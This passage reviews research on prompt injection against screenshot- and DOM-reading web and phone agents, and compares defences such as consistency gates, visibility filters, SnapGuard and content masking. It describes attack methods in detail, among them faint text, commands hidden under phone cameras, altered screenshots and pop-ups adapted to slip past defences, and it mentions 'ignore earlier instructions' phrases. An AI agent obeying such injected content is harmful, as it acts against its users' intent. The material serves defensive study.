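
### Text that a model reads and a person misses

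A model given a screenshot doesn't necessarily see what the user sees. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, documented this problem in Perplexity's Comet, a browser that let users take a screenshot of a page and ask its assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser company Brave, put instructions on a page in faint blue text on a yellow background. The assistant read the text in the screenshot and treated it as commands.

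Their report describes a demonstration and gives no success rate. They also could not tell whether the model read the faint words itself or received them from a separate text-recognition program.

In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how faint text can become before models fail to read it. They laid a neutral sentence over a phone screen at five levels of opacity, from 20% down to 2%, and gave each of six models 20 trials per level. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, read the sentence every time. The worst result was 18 out of 20, from a small phone model at 2% opacity. The sentence contained no instruction, so the trials did not test whether models would obey faint text.

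Zhang, Xie and colleagues say that people generally can't detect text below about 5% opacity, but they did not test this on people. They cite a 1968 study of striped patterns, which is weak evidence about words on a phone.

*When Agents See Differently* reports a test of whether people notice faint text. The text's colour differed from the background by 12 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about the contrast of black text at 5% opacity on a white page. None of the 195 participants noticed it unprompted. If they were typical users, the share who would notice is probably below 2%. The result doesn't show that the text was invisible, because some participants might have been able to read it if they had known where to look.

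The faint text was part of an attack meant to make an agent press a decoy button. It claimed, for example, that a feature was locked until the user pressed the button. The researchers fixed the wording before they ran the test tasks, so it had to work for requests they had not used to design it. In 546 tasks across 13 apps, agents running in the live apps pressed the decoy 67.2% of the time. That average includes attacks through accessibility text, so the rate for faint text alone could be different.

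For the visual attack, the researchers placed the decoy button underneath the phone's front camera. On many phones the camera sits in a hole in the display, but a screenshot is a complete rectangle and includes whatever the app drew there. The phone's rounded corners also hide part of the screenshot from the user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues put a short command in those corners, and all five phone agents they tested could read it.

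A screenshot can also be altered before it reaches the model. Four of those five agents saved each screenshot in storage that other apps could access. A malicious app with permission to use that storage inserted text into the image before the agent collected it, so the text never appeared on the user's display. This worked in at least 19 of 20 trials with each of the four agents. The fifth agent was not exposed to this attack because it sent the image directly to the computer running the agent.

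### Which agents each conflict reaches

The table shows what each kind of agent would receive. Researchers have tested only some of these combinations, and the other entries follow from how browsers and phones produce each input. Page structure has two columns because an accessibility tree leaves out much of the HTML.

An agent that reads both a screenshot and page structure is exposed to misleading content in either one, but it can detect some conflicts by comparing them. On LayerX's page, it could see that the words on the screen were missing from the DOM. Comparison would not expose faint text on a page, because the words appear in both the screenshot and the structure, and only a person would miss them.

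| Conflict | Screenshot only | Accessibility tree only | HTML only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in HTTP headers | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed if the program includes headers |
| Instructions in comments or metadata | Not exposed | Rarely exposed | Exposed |
| Text that is covered or extremely small | Rarely exposed | Usually exposed | Exposed |
| False label on a control | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
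| Altered font, harmful text on the screen | Receives the harmful text | Receives only the stored text | Receives only the stored text |
| Altered font, instructions in the stored text | Not exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Faint text typed into the page | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Faint text drawn into an image | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Content under a phone's camera or corners | Exposed | Exposed if the tree lists it | Does not apply to phone apps |
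| Screenshot altered after capture | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

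## Defences that compare, rank or remove channels

When an agent receives both a screenshot and page structure, its program can compare the two before clicking. The developer can also tell the model which one to prefer, or remove suspect content before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues tried some of these options in their click tests, where the screenshot was correct but two entries in the element list had swapped labels.

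### Four versions of one agent

Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B, InternVL3-8B and OS-Atlas-7B) went through the same tests four times. They always identified the element to click by its number in the list.

The agent first ran with no defence, and then with an instruction to give the screenshot priority. In the third run, the program cropped the chosen element from the screenshot and checked whether the image showed the requested label. If it didn't, the program did not click. The last version, which Zhang and colleagues call a consistency gate, used the same check, but when it failed, the program searched the other elements on the screen for one whose image showed the label and clicked that instead.

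The table gives the range across the four models. "Hijacked" means the agent clicked the element that wrongly had the requested label in the list. The error rate counts every failure to click the right element, including refusals.

| Defence | Web: hijacked | Web: refused | Web: error | Phone: hijacked | Phone: refused | Phone: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93–0.98 | 0 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.66–0.95 | 0 | 0.94–0.98 |
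| Instruction | 0.92–0.97 | 0 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.62–0.95 | 0 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Cropped-image check | 0.22–0.38 | 0.59–0.77 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.14–0.36 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Consistency gate | 0.28–0.43 | 0 | 0.56–0.75 | 0.55–0.77 | 0 | 0.68–0.94 |

The instruction had almost no effect in either setting. The cropped-image check prevented most hijacks, but agents using it completed almost no tasks because it could only refuse. Refusing is still much better than an unwanted click on Delete. On web pages, the check let through 22% to 40% of the wrong clicks it should have stopped, depending on the model.

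Only the gate reduced both hijacks and errors. On web pages, it led the agent to the right element in 25% to 44% of cases and required about two extra model queries per action.

On AndroidWorld's crowded phone screens, the gate needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra queries and was much less effective. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was hijacked 14% of the time with the check, which only refuses, and 77% with the gate, which goes on to search. Since the gate starts with the same check, its search must often have led back to the element the check had just rejected, perhaps because the program falls back on its original choice when the search finds nothing.

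But when labels were true, the check's refusals raised the error rate from about 1% to between 6% and 10% on web pages, and to as much as 48% on phones. If one tap in 100 involved a swapped label, then over 100 taps the check would prevent at most one hijack and, at the worst phone rate, cause about 40 needless failures. The gate kept the error rate on ordinary web pages within 4 percentage points of the undefended agent's.

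Both defences worked well against ghost nodes in the web tests. Undefended agents acted on the nonexistent element in 69% to 95% of cases. The rate fell to 0% with the check and 3% to 7% with the gate.

The gate relies on the list only for each element's position, but wrong positions can make it click the wrong element. Suppose a screen has a Save button above a Delete button, and the list labels both correctly but swaps their coordinates. When asked to save, the agent correctly picks the Save entry. The gate finds the word "Delete" at that entry's listed position and rejects the choice. It then finds "Save" at the position listed for the Delete entry, and clicks Delete. Zhang and colleagues treat altered coordinates as out of scope.

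Programs can also compare the current screen with an earlier screenshot. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.5 seconds between an agent's screenshot and its click. Checking the screen again just before the click took under a tenth of a second and caught all the visible changes in 180 trials. It caught almost none of the changes that were only in the page structure.

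### When one edit changes both channels

In the swapped-label tests, the screenshot was always right, so comparing it with the list could reveal the swap. But an attacker who inserts HTML into a page normally changes both channels, as in the injections that Liu and colleagues tested, so the two still agree.

This matters for any defence that counts on two checks being better than one. Suppose that each of two checks misses 10% of fake elements:

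```
both miss = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

independent errors:         0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01
the same edit fools both:   0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10
```

Two checks that each miss 10% of fakes will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if every edit that fools one also fools the other. Real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the two checks would miss 5.5% of fakes, more than five times what a designer who assumed independence would expect.

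Agreement can also be poor evidence that an element is genuine. In an invented but plausible example, the channels agree on 95% of honest elements and 99% of those an attacker has inserted. Agreement then multiplies the odds that an element is honest by 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, which barely changes them. Disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.01, or 5, so a mismatch would suggest a careless website more than an attacker.

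In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in a system with otherwise strong protection. One model writes a complete plan, including what to do if a cookie banner or login page appears, before any model looks at the screen. Another model then reads the screen and reports what is there, so text on a page cannot add a step to the plan. This design makes the system less capable, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a set of desktop tasks.

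A page can still mislead the model that reads the screen and send the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. Foerster and colleagues considered two ways to catch this. One compares the model's output with the DOM, but it can fail because an attacker who supplies part of a page also supplies that part of the DOM. The other uses a second vision model to check the first one's answer. This can help because an image designed to fool one model often fails to fool another, but an attacker can instead aim for a false answer that the second model is likely to accept.

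Simply giving an agent a second channel isn't a reliable defence either, since Korgul and colleagues found no clear effect from adding one.

Comparison is still useful when an attack leaves the two channels different, as with altered fonts, false labels or a screenshot changed after capture.

### Removing text that people cannot see

Another approach is to delete hidden text before the model reads the page. *The Cognitive Firewall* (Lan and Kaul, 2026) describes a filter that uses the browser's calculations of how each element will look. It blocks a page if it finds text that has an opacity below 0.1, has a font size near zero, or is deliberately placed outside the visible area. It allows content that a visitor could reach by scrolling.

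The filter takes about 0.06 milliseconds, but on its own it stopped only 89 of 677 attacks (13.1%). Most of the attacks it missed did not depend on hidden text, so it shouldn't be expected to catch them. But about 240 of the 677 did, and it caught only 37% of those. One likely reason is that some attacks put text behind other elements, which the published rule does not test for. The rule also leaves out elements no more than one pixel wide or high, where Khodayari and colleagues found many injections on real pages.

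Lan and Kaul then tried 300 attacks designed with knowledge of how the defences worked, and the filter stopped none of them. Some of these attacks worded harmful requests like polite business messages, so a test for hidden text would not detect them.

The filter is one part of a larger system, which also uses a language model to look for manipulation and fixed rules to block unapproved web requests. The full system stopped all but six of the original 677 attacks and all but two of the 300, while wrongly blocking 1.7% of harmless tasks. Most of that protection came from checking the page's content and what the agent was about to do.

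Visibility filtering can help with some mismatches that aren't attacks, because it can remove leftover entries for elements no longer on the screen. But it has to keep text meant for screen readers, like the hidden copies of prices on Booking.com. For this reason, Lan and Kaul's filter doesn't remove accessibility labels, so a false label on a visible button would get through. Words inside an image would also get through.

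### Detectors that read the screenshot

An agent that works only from screenshots has no page structure to filter. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for such agents that checks for two signs of an attack.

The first is an unusually smooth picture. At each pixel, the detector measures how sharply the brightness changes, and then calculates how much this value varies over the whole screenshot:

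```
score = average of (change²) − (average change)²
```

An ordinary page full of text and photographs has a high score, because sharp edges sit next to flat areas. Du and colleagues found that pages with injections tend to score lower. Two harmless examples scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

The detector also extracts text from the screenshot, once from the original image and once with the near-white areas inverted to bring out pale lettering. It then searches the text for phrases that ask the reader to click something, enter a password, follow a link or ignore earlier instructions.

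SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average, in 1.8 seconds per image and without a graphics processor. GPT-4o, when asked to spot attacks, caught 55% and took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard's detection rate across the eight types of attack ranged from 82% for one kind of visible injection to 13% for altered product pictures within a full screenshot.

Its average false-alarm rate of 9% is also misleading, because the rate was 4% for single images and 14% for the full screenshots that agents send. At 14% per screen, a harmless ten-screen task would set off at least one alarm 78% of the time if the errors were independent. But screens from one website look alike, so the alarms would probably cluster on certain sites and might make them unusable.

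### Attackers who know the defence

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on attacks that other researchers had created without it in mind. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested SnapGuard and other defences against an attacker who knew how each one worked (*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*).

The researchers made 360 pages by placing pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. The pop-ups looked like ordinary messages, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, but the button led to a malicious download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions. Half the pages were for an agent that received only screenshots, and half for a browser agent that also received a numbered list of elements.

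The attacker was a language model with up to ten attempts per page to reword the pop-up and change the page's background. After each attempt, it received feedback on the defence's response. It had no access to the defence's code or model weights, but the feedback could include the defence's measurements, such as the values SnapGuard had calculated for a page. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed anything into the fake sign-in page or granted the permission before the defence intervened.

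The table shows success rates for the original and adapted pop-ups. It includes SnapGuard and the two other defences that made a clear difference. DeAction is a separate model that checks whether each action fits the user's task, and the "worked examples" are four demonstrations of cautious reasoning in the agent's prompt. The averages for the original pop-ups are calculated from the published rates.

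| Defence | Browser agent: original | Browser agent: adapted | Screenshot agent: original | Screenshot agent: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Worked examples | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average, all defences | 81.4% | 91.99% | 78.2% | 91.87% |

There were 11 defences for the browser agent and 10 for the screenshot agent. Most failed even before the attacker adapted. Several stop nearly all attacks when a pop-up openly states its malicious purpose, but these pop-ups did not.

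SnapGuard seemed to be the exception, but largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness score, and plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots pushed most of the pages below the alarm threshold. An attacker who can choose the background can probably raise the score without changing the instructions in the pop-up.

Comparing the two channels would not have helped here either, because the screenshot and the browser agent's list of page elements both made the button look harmless. The list gave only each element's number, role and label, so it left out the button's destination, which was in the page's HTML. A defence would have to look up that destination.

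Retraining a detector on the attack pages cut the attack success rate to zero for both agents. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the browser agent, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to recognize pop-ups more than attacks. DeAction also interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser agent.

These results are for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model. Without a defence, about nine in ten of the pop-ups succeeded against it. The adapted pages also worked on two other open-weight models, of 12 and 30 billion parameters, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. The tests included no leading closed models. The sign-in test is also strict, because it would count an agent that typed a made-up username as compromised.

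### Masking what the site's owner did not write

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding every part of a page that the site's owner cannot vouch for, such as reviews, comments and advertisements, so that the defence, unlike a detector, does not have to recognize an attack. The program replaces these parts of the DOM with labelled placeholders before the browser draws the page. This removes the text from both the screenshot and the page structure, so the defence still applies when one edit could change both.

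Some tasks require the hidden content. To find out whether a review is positive, for example, the agent sends a question to a separate model that can read the review but cannot act. That model may reply only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. An instruction to visit another website doesn't fit any of these, so it cannot reach the agent.

Nikolić and colleagues tested masking with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. No injections succeeded in a strengthened version of WASP, a benchmark of attacks in user posts. On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, the agents did about as well with masking as without it, but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much to run. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the agent had less to read.

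On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, some tasks needed actual text from the hidden parts, such as a description of a requested feature. The agent could solve these only if the user approved the text first. Approval works as long as the user notices anything malicious, which becomes less likely as the agent requests more approvals.

The guarantee depends on an honest site owner and correct labels. Labelling a site by hand took 15 to 30 rules, each covering one kind of element. Nikolić and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from a copy of the page's code with all the text removed, so that injections could not influence it. Their figures imply that it missed none of the untrusted kinds of element on Reddit, 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. Attackers could exploit any kind it missed, so automatic labels don't yet support a guarantee.

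Masking also cannot keep false facts from reaching the agent. If an attacker's post misleads the separate model, that model can answer "yes" when the correct answer is "no", and the agent cannot detect the error. The program asks about each post separately, which stops one fake review from affecting the model's answers about the others. But an agent that must pick one item from a list can still pick the wrong one.

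### Training on attacks in both channels

Liu and colleagues trained the model to resist attacks without changing the page. They used Gemma-3-12B, a smaller model from the same family as the one in their earlier comparison of injections. They first trained it on successful runs by the larger Gemma-3-27B, then on pages with injections, using sample reasoning that kept to the user's task and never mentioned the attack. Finally, they trained two copies of the model against each other, one attacking and one doing the task. Every injection changed the screenshot and the accessibility tree together.

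They tested the result on MiniWoB++ tasks that the model had not trained on, and on 100 harder tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of realistic websites. They counted an attack as successful if the agent revealed private data. The comparison included a prompt that warned the agent about security.

| Agent | MiniWoB++: attacks succeeded | MiniWoB++: tasks completed | VisualWebArena: attacks succeeded | VisualWebArena: tasks completed |
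|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Security prompt only | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Trained | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| Trained, with prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Training cut the attack success rate on VisualWebArena by 19.8 percentage points, about three times the standard error of the difference (6.4). The gain in completed tasks was 4.0 points with a standard error of 3.8, so it could easily be due to chance. Both improvements are clear on MiniWoB++, which had many more runs.

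The prompt alone prevented more leaks than the training did. Liu and colleagues object that the prompt made the agent too cautious to finish its work, but the evidence for this is a drop in task completion from 6.2% to 3.1% on VisualWebArena, or about three tasks. On MiniWoB++, the agent with the prompt completed slightly more tasks than the untrained one. The better argument for training is that the trained agent completed far more MiniWoB++ tasks than the agent with only a prompt, and that the two methods worked well together.

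The attacker in these tests was a fixed model that had not adapted to the trained agent. During training, an attacker that had practised for five rounds succeeded three times as often as one that had not practised. The 21.4% may therefore understate how often a determined attacker could succeed.

### Honest mismatches and attacks

A stale price and a planted form require different defences. When a price is stale, one channel is usually right and the agent has to work out which, but both channels may accurately show a planted form that the agent should ignore.

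| Defence | Honest mismatch | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to trust the screenshot | Helped GPT-5.4 read values, but not the open-weight models click | No help if the screenshot shows the attack |
| Cropped-image check or consistency gate | Stops or repairs some wrong clicks | Catches false labels only if the screenshot is still correct |
| Checking the screen again before a click | Catches visible changes since the last look | Catches visible last-second changes |
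| Visibility filter | Removes some ghost nodes | Removes some hidden text |
| Screenshot detector | Not designed for this | Catches familiar attacks, but few adapted ones |
| Masking untrusted content | No effect on the owner's own mistakes | Blocks instructions in masked areas, but not false facts |
| Training on attacks in both channels | Not tested | Roughly halved leaks |

The two aims can also conflict. Telling an agent to trust the screenshot should help it with stale prices, but it could also make the agent more vulnerable to injections in the screenshot. Gemma-3-27B tried to use private data more often when an injection was in the screenshot than when it was in the tree. None of these studies measured both effects in the same agent.

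## Designing a conflict test that separates seeing, weighing and acting

A detector can also look for injections in the numbers a model computes as it reads a page. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained one that told injected pages from clean ones almost perfectly, but it did just as well when they replaced the injection with gibberish. A test of which channel an agent trusts can go wrong in the same way, by measuring a side effect of editing the page.

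### A near-perfect score for the wrong thing

Li and colleagues replayed 80 recorded web tasks to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and inserted an injection at one step of each. The injection was a banner on the screenshot, an entry in the accessibility tree, or text in a tool's output. For each type, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to score how likely a step is to contain an injection. They tested the probes on 20 tasks held out of training.

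They measured success by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen injected step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test tasks had 20 injected steps and about 200 clean ones, which makes roughly 4,000 pairs. For banners the AUC was 0.998, so the probe ranked only about eight pairs incorrectly.

Li and colleagues then changed the banner's contents but kept its position, font and colours, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe. The brackets show 95% intervals.

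| Banner | AUC against clean steps | AUC of the injection against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 (0.327–0.647) |
| Harmless command | 0.993 | 0.718 (0.585–0.867) |
| Coloured box with no text | 0.691 | 0.990 (0.970–1.000) |

The probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. It did not separate injections from gibberish detectably better than chance, although the interval was wide enough to hide a moderate difference. The gibberish also kept the injections' mix of capitals and punctuation. The probe may have picked up some meaning, since it scored the injection above the harmless command in 18 of 20 tasks, but the 20 tasks shared only five harmless commands.

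The more closely matched control showed that the probe was not responding to malicious content, although an earlier control had suggested it was. The earlier control used harmless banners that differed from the injections in colour, length and style, and the probe barely separated those banners from clean pages (AUC 0.537).

The text injections had a different flaw. The probe scored 0.705 for the tree and 0.771 for tool output, but a classifier given only four facts about each step, such as the length of the prompt, scored 1.000 on both. One of the facts was how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. This difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so a perfect score on this test required no understanding of the text. A detector in real use would have no clean version for comparison, so this classifier is not a practical defence.

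Li and colleagues added these controls after seeing the 0.998, and they tested them on one model. Controls should match everything except the property under test. Such controls are called nuisance-matched because they hold constant the differences that would otherwise confuse the result.

### Two versions of every page

A conflict test varies which channel carries which value, but editing one channel can also change other things, such as the length of the text or the look of the pixels. Zhang and colleagues checked for changes in the look of the pixels by redrawing the original words on the screenshot.

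An experimenter could avoid most editing by building each page twice. Suppose version A of a hotel page lists the price as $90 and version B lists it as $95. The browser renders both normally, and the experimenter saves a screenshot and an accessibility tree from each. The experimenter then creates a conflict by pairing the screenshot of one version with the tree of the other, much as Liu and colleagues did with injections.

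| Screenshot | Tree | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Whether the agent can do the task at all |
| A | Withheld | How well it reads the screenshot |
| Withheld | A | How well it reads the tree |
| Withheld | Withheld | Which value it guesses without evidence |
| A | B | Which channel it follows |
| B | A | Which channel it follows when the values trade places |

The experimenter would also run the first three rows with version B. The experimenter should ask for the price currently on the screen, because this wording defines the right answer without revealing which channel is accurate.

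Both directions are necessary because a model may favour a particular value, whichever channel it is in. GPT-5.4 followed the screenshot on 45% of web elements when the screenshot had the original text, but on 35% when the tree had it. A calculation in log-odds separates the two influences:

```
log-odds of following the screenshot:  45% → −0.20     35% → −0.62

lean between channels:       (−0.20 − 0.62) / 2 = −0.41, or a rate of 40%
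pull of the original text:   (−0.20 + 0.62) / 2 =  0.21
```

With 120 probes, a ten-point difference could be chance. But a test in one direction would have attributed any such pull to the channel.

For the single-channel rows, the experimenter should remove the other channel completely rather than leave it in. *Learning new perceptual skills*, a study of how people judge depth, measured each cue while holding the other constant. It warns that the constant cue can contradict the cue being measured and make that cue seem noisier than it is.

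### Making each channel less reliable

The experimenter can make the screenshot harder to read by blurring it or lowering its resolution, but the same setting affects models very differently. In *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of extracting data from documents, cutting the resolution from 200 to 50 dots per inch lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 4.7 for the much smaller InternVL3.5-2B. The experimenter therefore has to set the blur or resolution separately for each model, using its answers when given only the screenshot.

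Estimating legibility with another program may not work. Vankadaru and DuTell scored each image with CLIP, the image encoder that the models in that analysis used, but the scores predicted the models' answers on new images less well than the level of blur did.

The tree needs different treatment because its text stays legible when it is wrong. The experimenter can replace a share of the page's other entries with versions from an earlier state, so that an agent comparing them with the screenshot could notice that the tree is partly out of date. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), a benchmark that damages text, images and audio in four steps, keeps the correct answer the same at every step, and this test should do the same. An entry that is outdated at one level should stay outdated at all higher levels, as Barua and colleagues kept each scrambled word scrambled.

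Suppose the target entry is as likely to be outdated as any other, and an outdated entry always gives the wrong one of the two values. If a share q of the entries is outdated, the tree should then count for this much:

```
log-odds that the target entry is current = ln((1 − q) / q)

q = 10%:  2.2        q = 30%:  0.8        q = 50%:  0
```

Blur lowers accuracy when the agent has only the screenshot, but outdated entries elsewhere in the tree need not affect its answer when it has only the tree, because it has nothing to compare them with. An equation that only adds up the evidence from each channel alone would therefore predict that these entries have no effect. If the agent follows the tree less as the share of outdated entries rises, it has probably compared the channels and inferred that one is stale, as causal inference would require.

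The size of the conflict should vary too. Studies of people usually keep it small, since a large gap can make an observer discard a cue. Tests on web pages have mostly used large conflicts. In Zhang and colleagues' edited probes, the median pair of values differed in about 89% of its characters, compared with 80% for the natural mismatches. A test could pair $90 with $95 in some trials and with $400 in others. Blur makes 90 easier to confuse with 95 than with 400, so each pair needs its own single-channel measurements.

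### What three rules predict

Let t be the log-odds that a model gives to the tree's value when it has only the tree, and v the log-odds that it gives to the screenshot's value when it has only the screenshot. Leaving aside any preference for a particular value, which the reversed conflicts can cancel, three simple rules make different predictions about the conflict trials:

```
fixed preference:         the same structure-following rate at every t and v
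more confident channel:   log-odds of the tree's value = t if t > v, otherwise −v
weighted combination:     log-odds of the tree's value = tree weight × t − screenshot weight × v
```

In this invented example, the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly from the tree alone (t = 3). The fixed preference for the tree is 60%, and the weighted combination gives both channels a weight of 1. Each cell shows the chance that the model answers with the tree's value.

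| Chance of being right from the screenshot alone | Fixed preference | More confident channel | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% (v = 4) | 60% | 2% | 27% |
| 92% (v = 2.5) | 60% | 95% | 62% |
| 73% (v = 1) | 60% | 95% | 88% |
| 50% (v = 0) | 60% | 95% | 95% |

An unreadable screenshot cannot distinguish the last two rules, because the model has only the tree to use under either one. The rules are much easier to tell apart when the two channels are about equally strong.

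Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, found this problem in the best-known human experiment. At three of Ernst and Banks's four noise levels, people looked no more precise with both senses than with the better one alone. Only the level where sight and touch were nearly equal in precision clearly favoured combining them. Scarfe also simulated experiments with four observers, about 150 trials per measured curve and one cue twice as variable as the other. These experiments distinguished combining the cues from using the better one only about a quarter of the time.

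An experimenter also has to fit the rival rules to the same data, because a good fit to one rule is not enough to show that observers follow it. Scarfe simulated observers who combined cues and compared their results with the predictions of the better-cue rule. Although that rule was wrong for these observers, it often fitted about as well as the combination rule had in published studies.

Trials on which the channels agree provide another check, since combining them should reduce errors. GPT-5.4 got 111 of 120 web elements right with either channel alone, so its odds of being right were about 12 to 1. Adding the log-odds for the two channels multiplies their odds, giving about 152 to 1. That predicts 0.8 errors in 120 elements with both channels, and the model made one.

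That result is consistent with the model combining the two channels, but does not prove it. If GPT-5.4 was unsure whenever it was wrong, choosing the channel it was more confident in on each page could also have corrected nearly all the errors. The agreement trials therefore also need the degraded inputs and a measure of the model's confidence on each page. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can get this from its probabilities. With a closed model, the experimenter may have to estimate it by asking the same question many times with some randomness in the answers.

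To estimate the weights, an experimenter could split the data as Barua and colleagues did, putting all versions of a question in either the fitting set or the test set, so that no test question had been used for fitting.

No published study appears to have fitted reliability weights to a model reading a real DOM or accessibility tree. Barua and colleagues fitted weights to models reading prose, as did Xie and Alanwar. Zhang and colleagues used page structure but didn't fit weights. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, might save some of the work because it can give an agent the screenshot, the tree or both, but researchers would still have to create the conflicts between them.

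### Recording the belief and the click separately

The agent should answer the question about the screen in one session and click in another, with the same inputs, because stating an answer might influence the click. For click tasks, the two versions of a page can swap the labels of two buttons. The agent should name its target by element reference in some runs and by coordinate in others, since the action format alone can decide the outcome.

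The tester can then trace each failure to a stage. If the agent gets the value wrong from the screenshot alone, it misread the screenshot. If it reads the screenshot correctly but gives the tree's value when it has both, the failure is in the weighing. The perception-fusion gap counts these failures. If the agent states the right belief but clicks the wrong button, the problem is in the action or its format. A correct guess can still put a page in the wrong group, so these labels are more reliable for rates than for single pages.

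The screenshot should come first in half the runs of every condition. Putting it first lowered GPT-5.4's structure-following rate much more on web text (from 55% to 24%) than on desktop graphics (from 32% to 23%), so a correction calculated on one kind of element would not work for another.

The order can also help show whether beliefs cause clicks. If they do, putting the screenshot first should also reduce GPT-5.4's wrong clicks, which were more common when it believed the structure (65%) than when it believed the screenshot (26%):

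```
structure first:    0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.26 = 0.47
screenshot first:   0.24 × 0.65 + 0.76 × 0.26 = 0.35
```

If the rate stayed at 47%, the belief would probably not be driving the clicks. A fall to about 35% would support a causal link, although the order might also affect clicks directly. If each order used different pages, the experimenter would need about 260 pages per order for an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

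### How many pages the test needs

For a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error depends on the number of pages, n:

```
margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

n = 42:    15 percentage points
n = 120:    9 percentage points
n = 385:    5 percentage points
```

Zhang and colleagues had 120 web-text probes and 42 stale values. Margins of error based on those counts assume independent pages, but the 120 probes came from only 29 groups of related pages. Accounting for this grouping widened the interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 41% structure-following rate to 29% to 53%, about what 65 independent probes would give. GPT-5.4's interval hardly widened.

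The 42 stale values came from 11 sites. If results from the same site had a correlation of 0.3, those 42 would be equivalent to about 23 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to about 20 points. Adding new sites would therefore reduce the margin more than adding tickers from the same sites.

Testing every condition on the same pages makes comparisons more precise. GPT-4o followed the structure 17 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4, and the two models differed on 36 of the 120 probes. Because both models answered the same probes, the margin of error on the 17-point difference is about 9 points. It would have been about 12 if each model had answered a separate set of 120.

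In a full design, four levels of blur, four shares of outdated entries, two sizes of conflict, two directions and two input orders make 128 conflict conditions. Testing each condition with one belief question and two click formats takes 384 runs per page, or 153,600 for 400 pages. Using a balanced eighth of the combinations for each page would cut the total to 19,200, plus the single-channel and agreement runs. The fitted rules pool information across conditions, so no single combination needs 385 pages.

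Before paying for any of these runs, the experimenter can simulate agents that follow each rule, as Scarfe did. If the analysis often misidentifies the rule a simulated agent follows, the design needs more pages or more closely matched channels.
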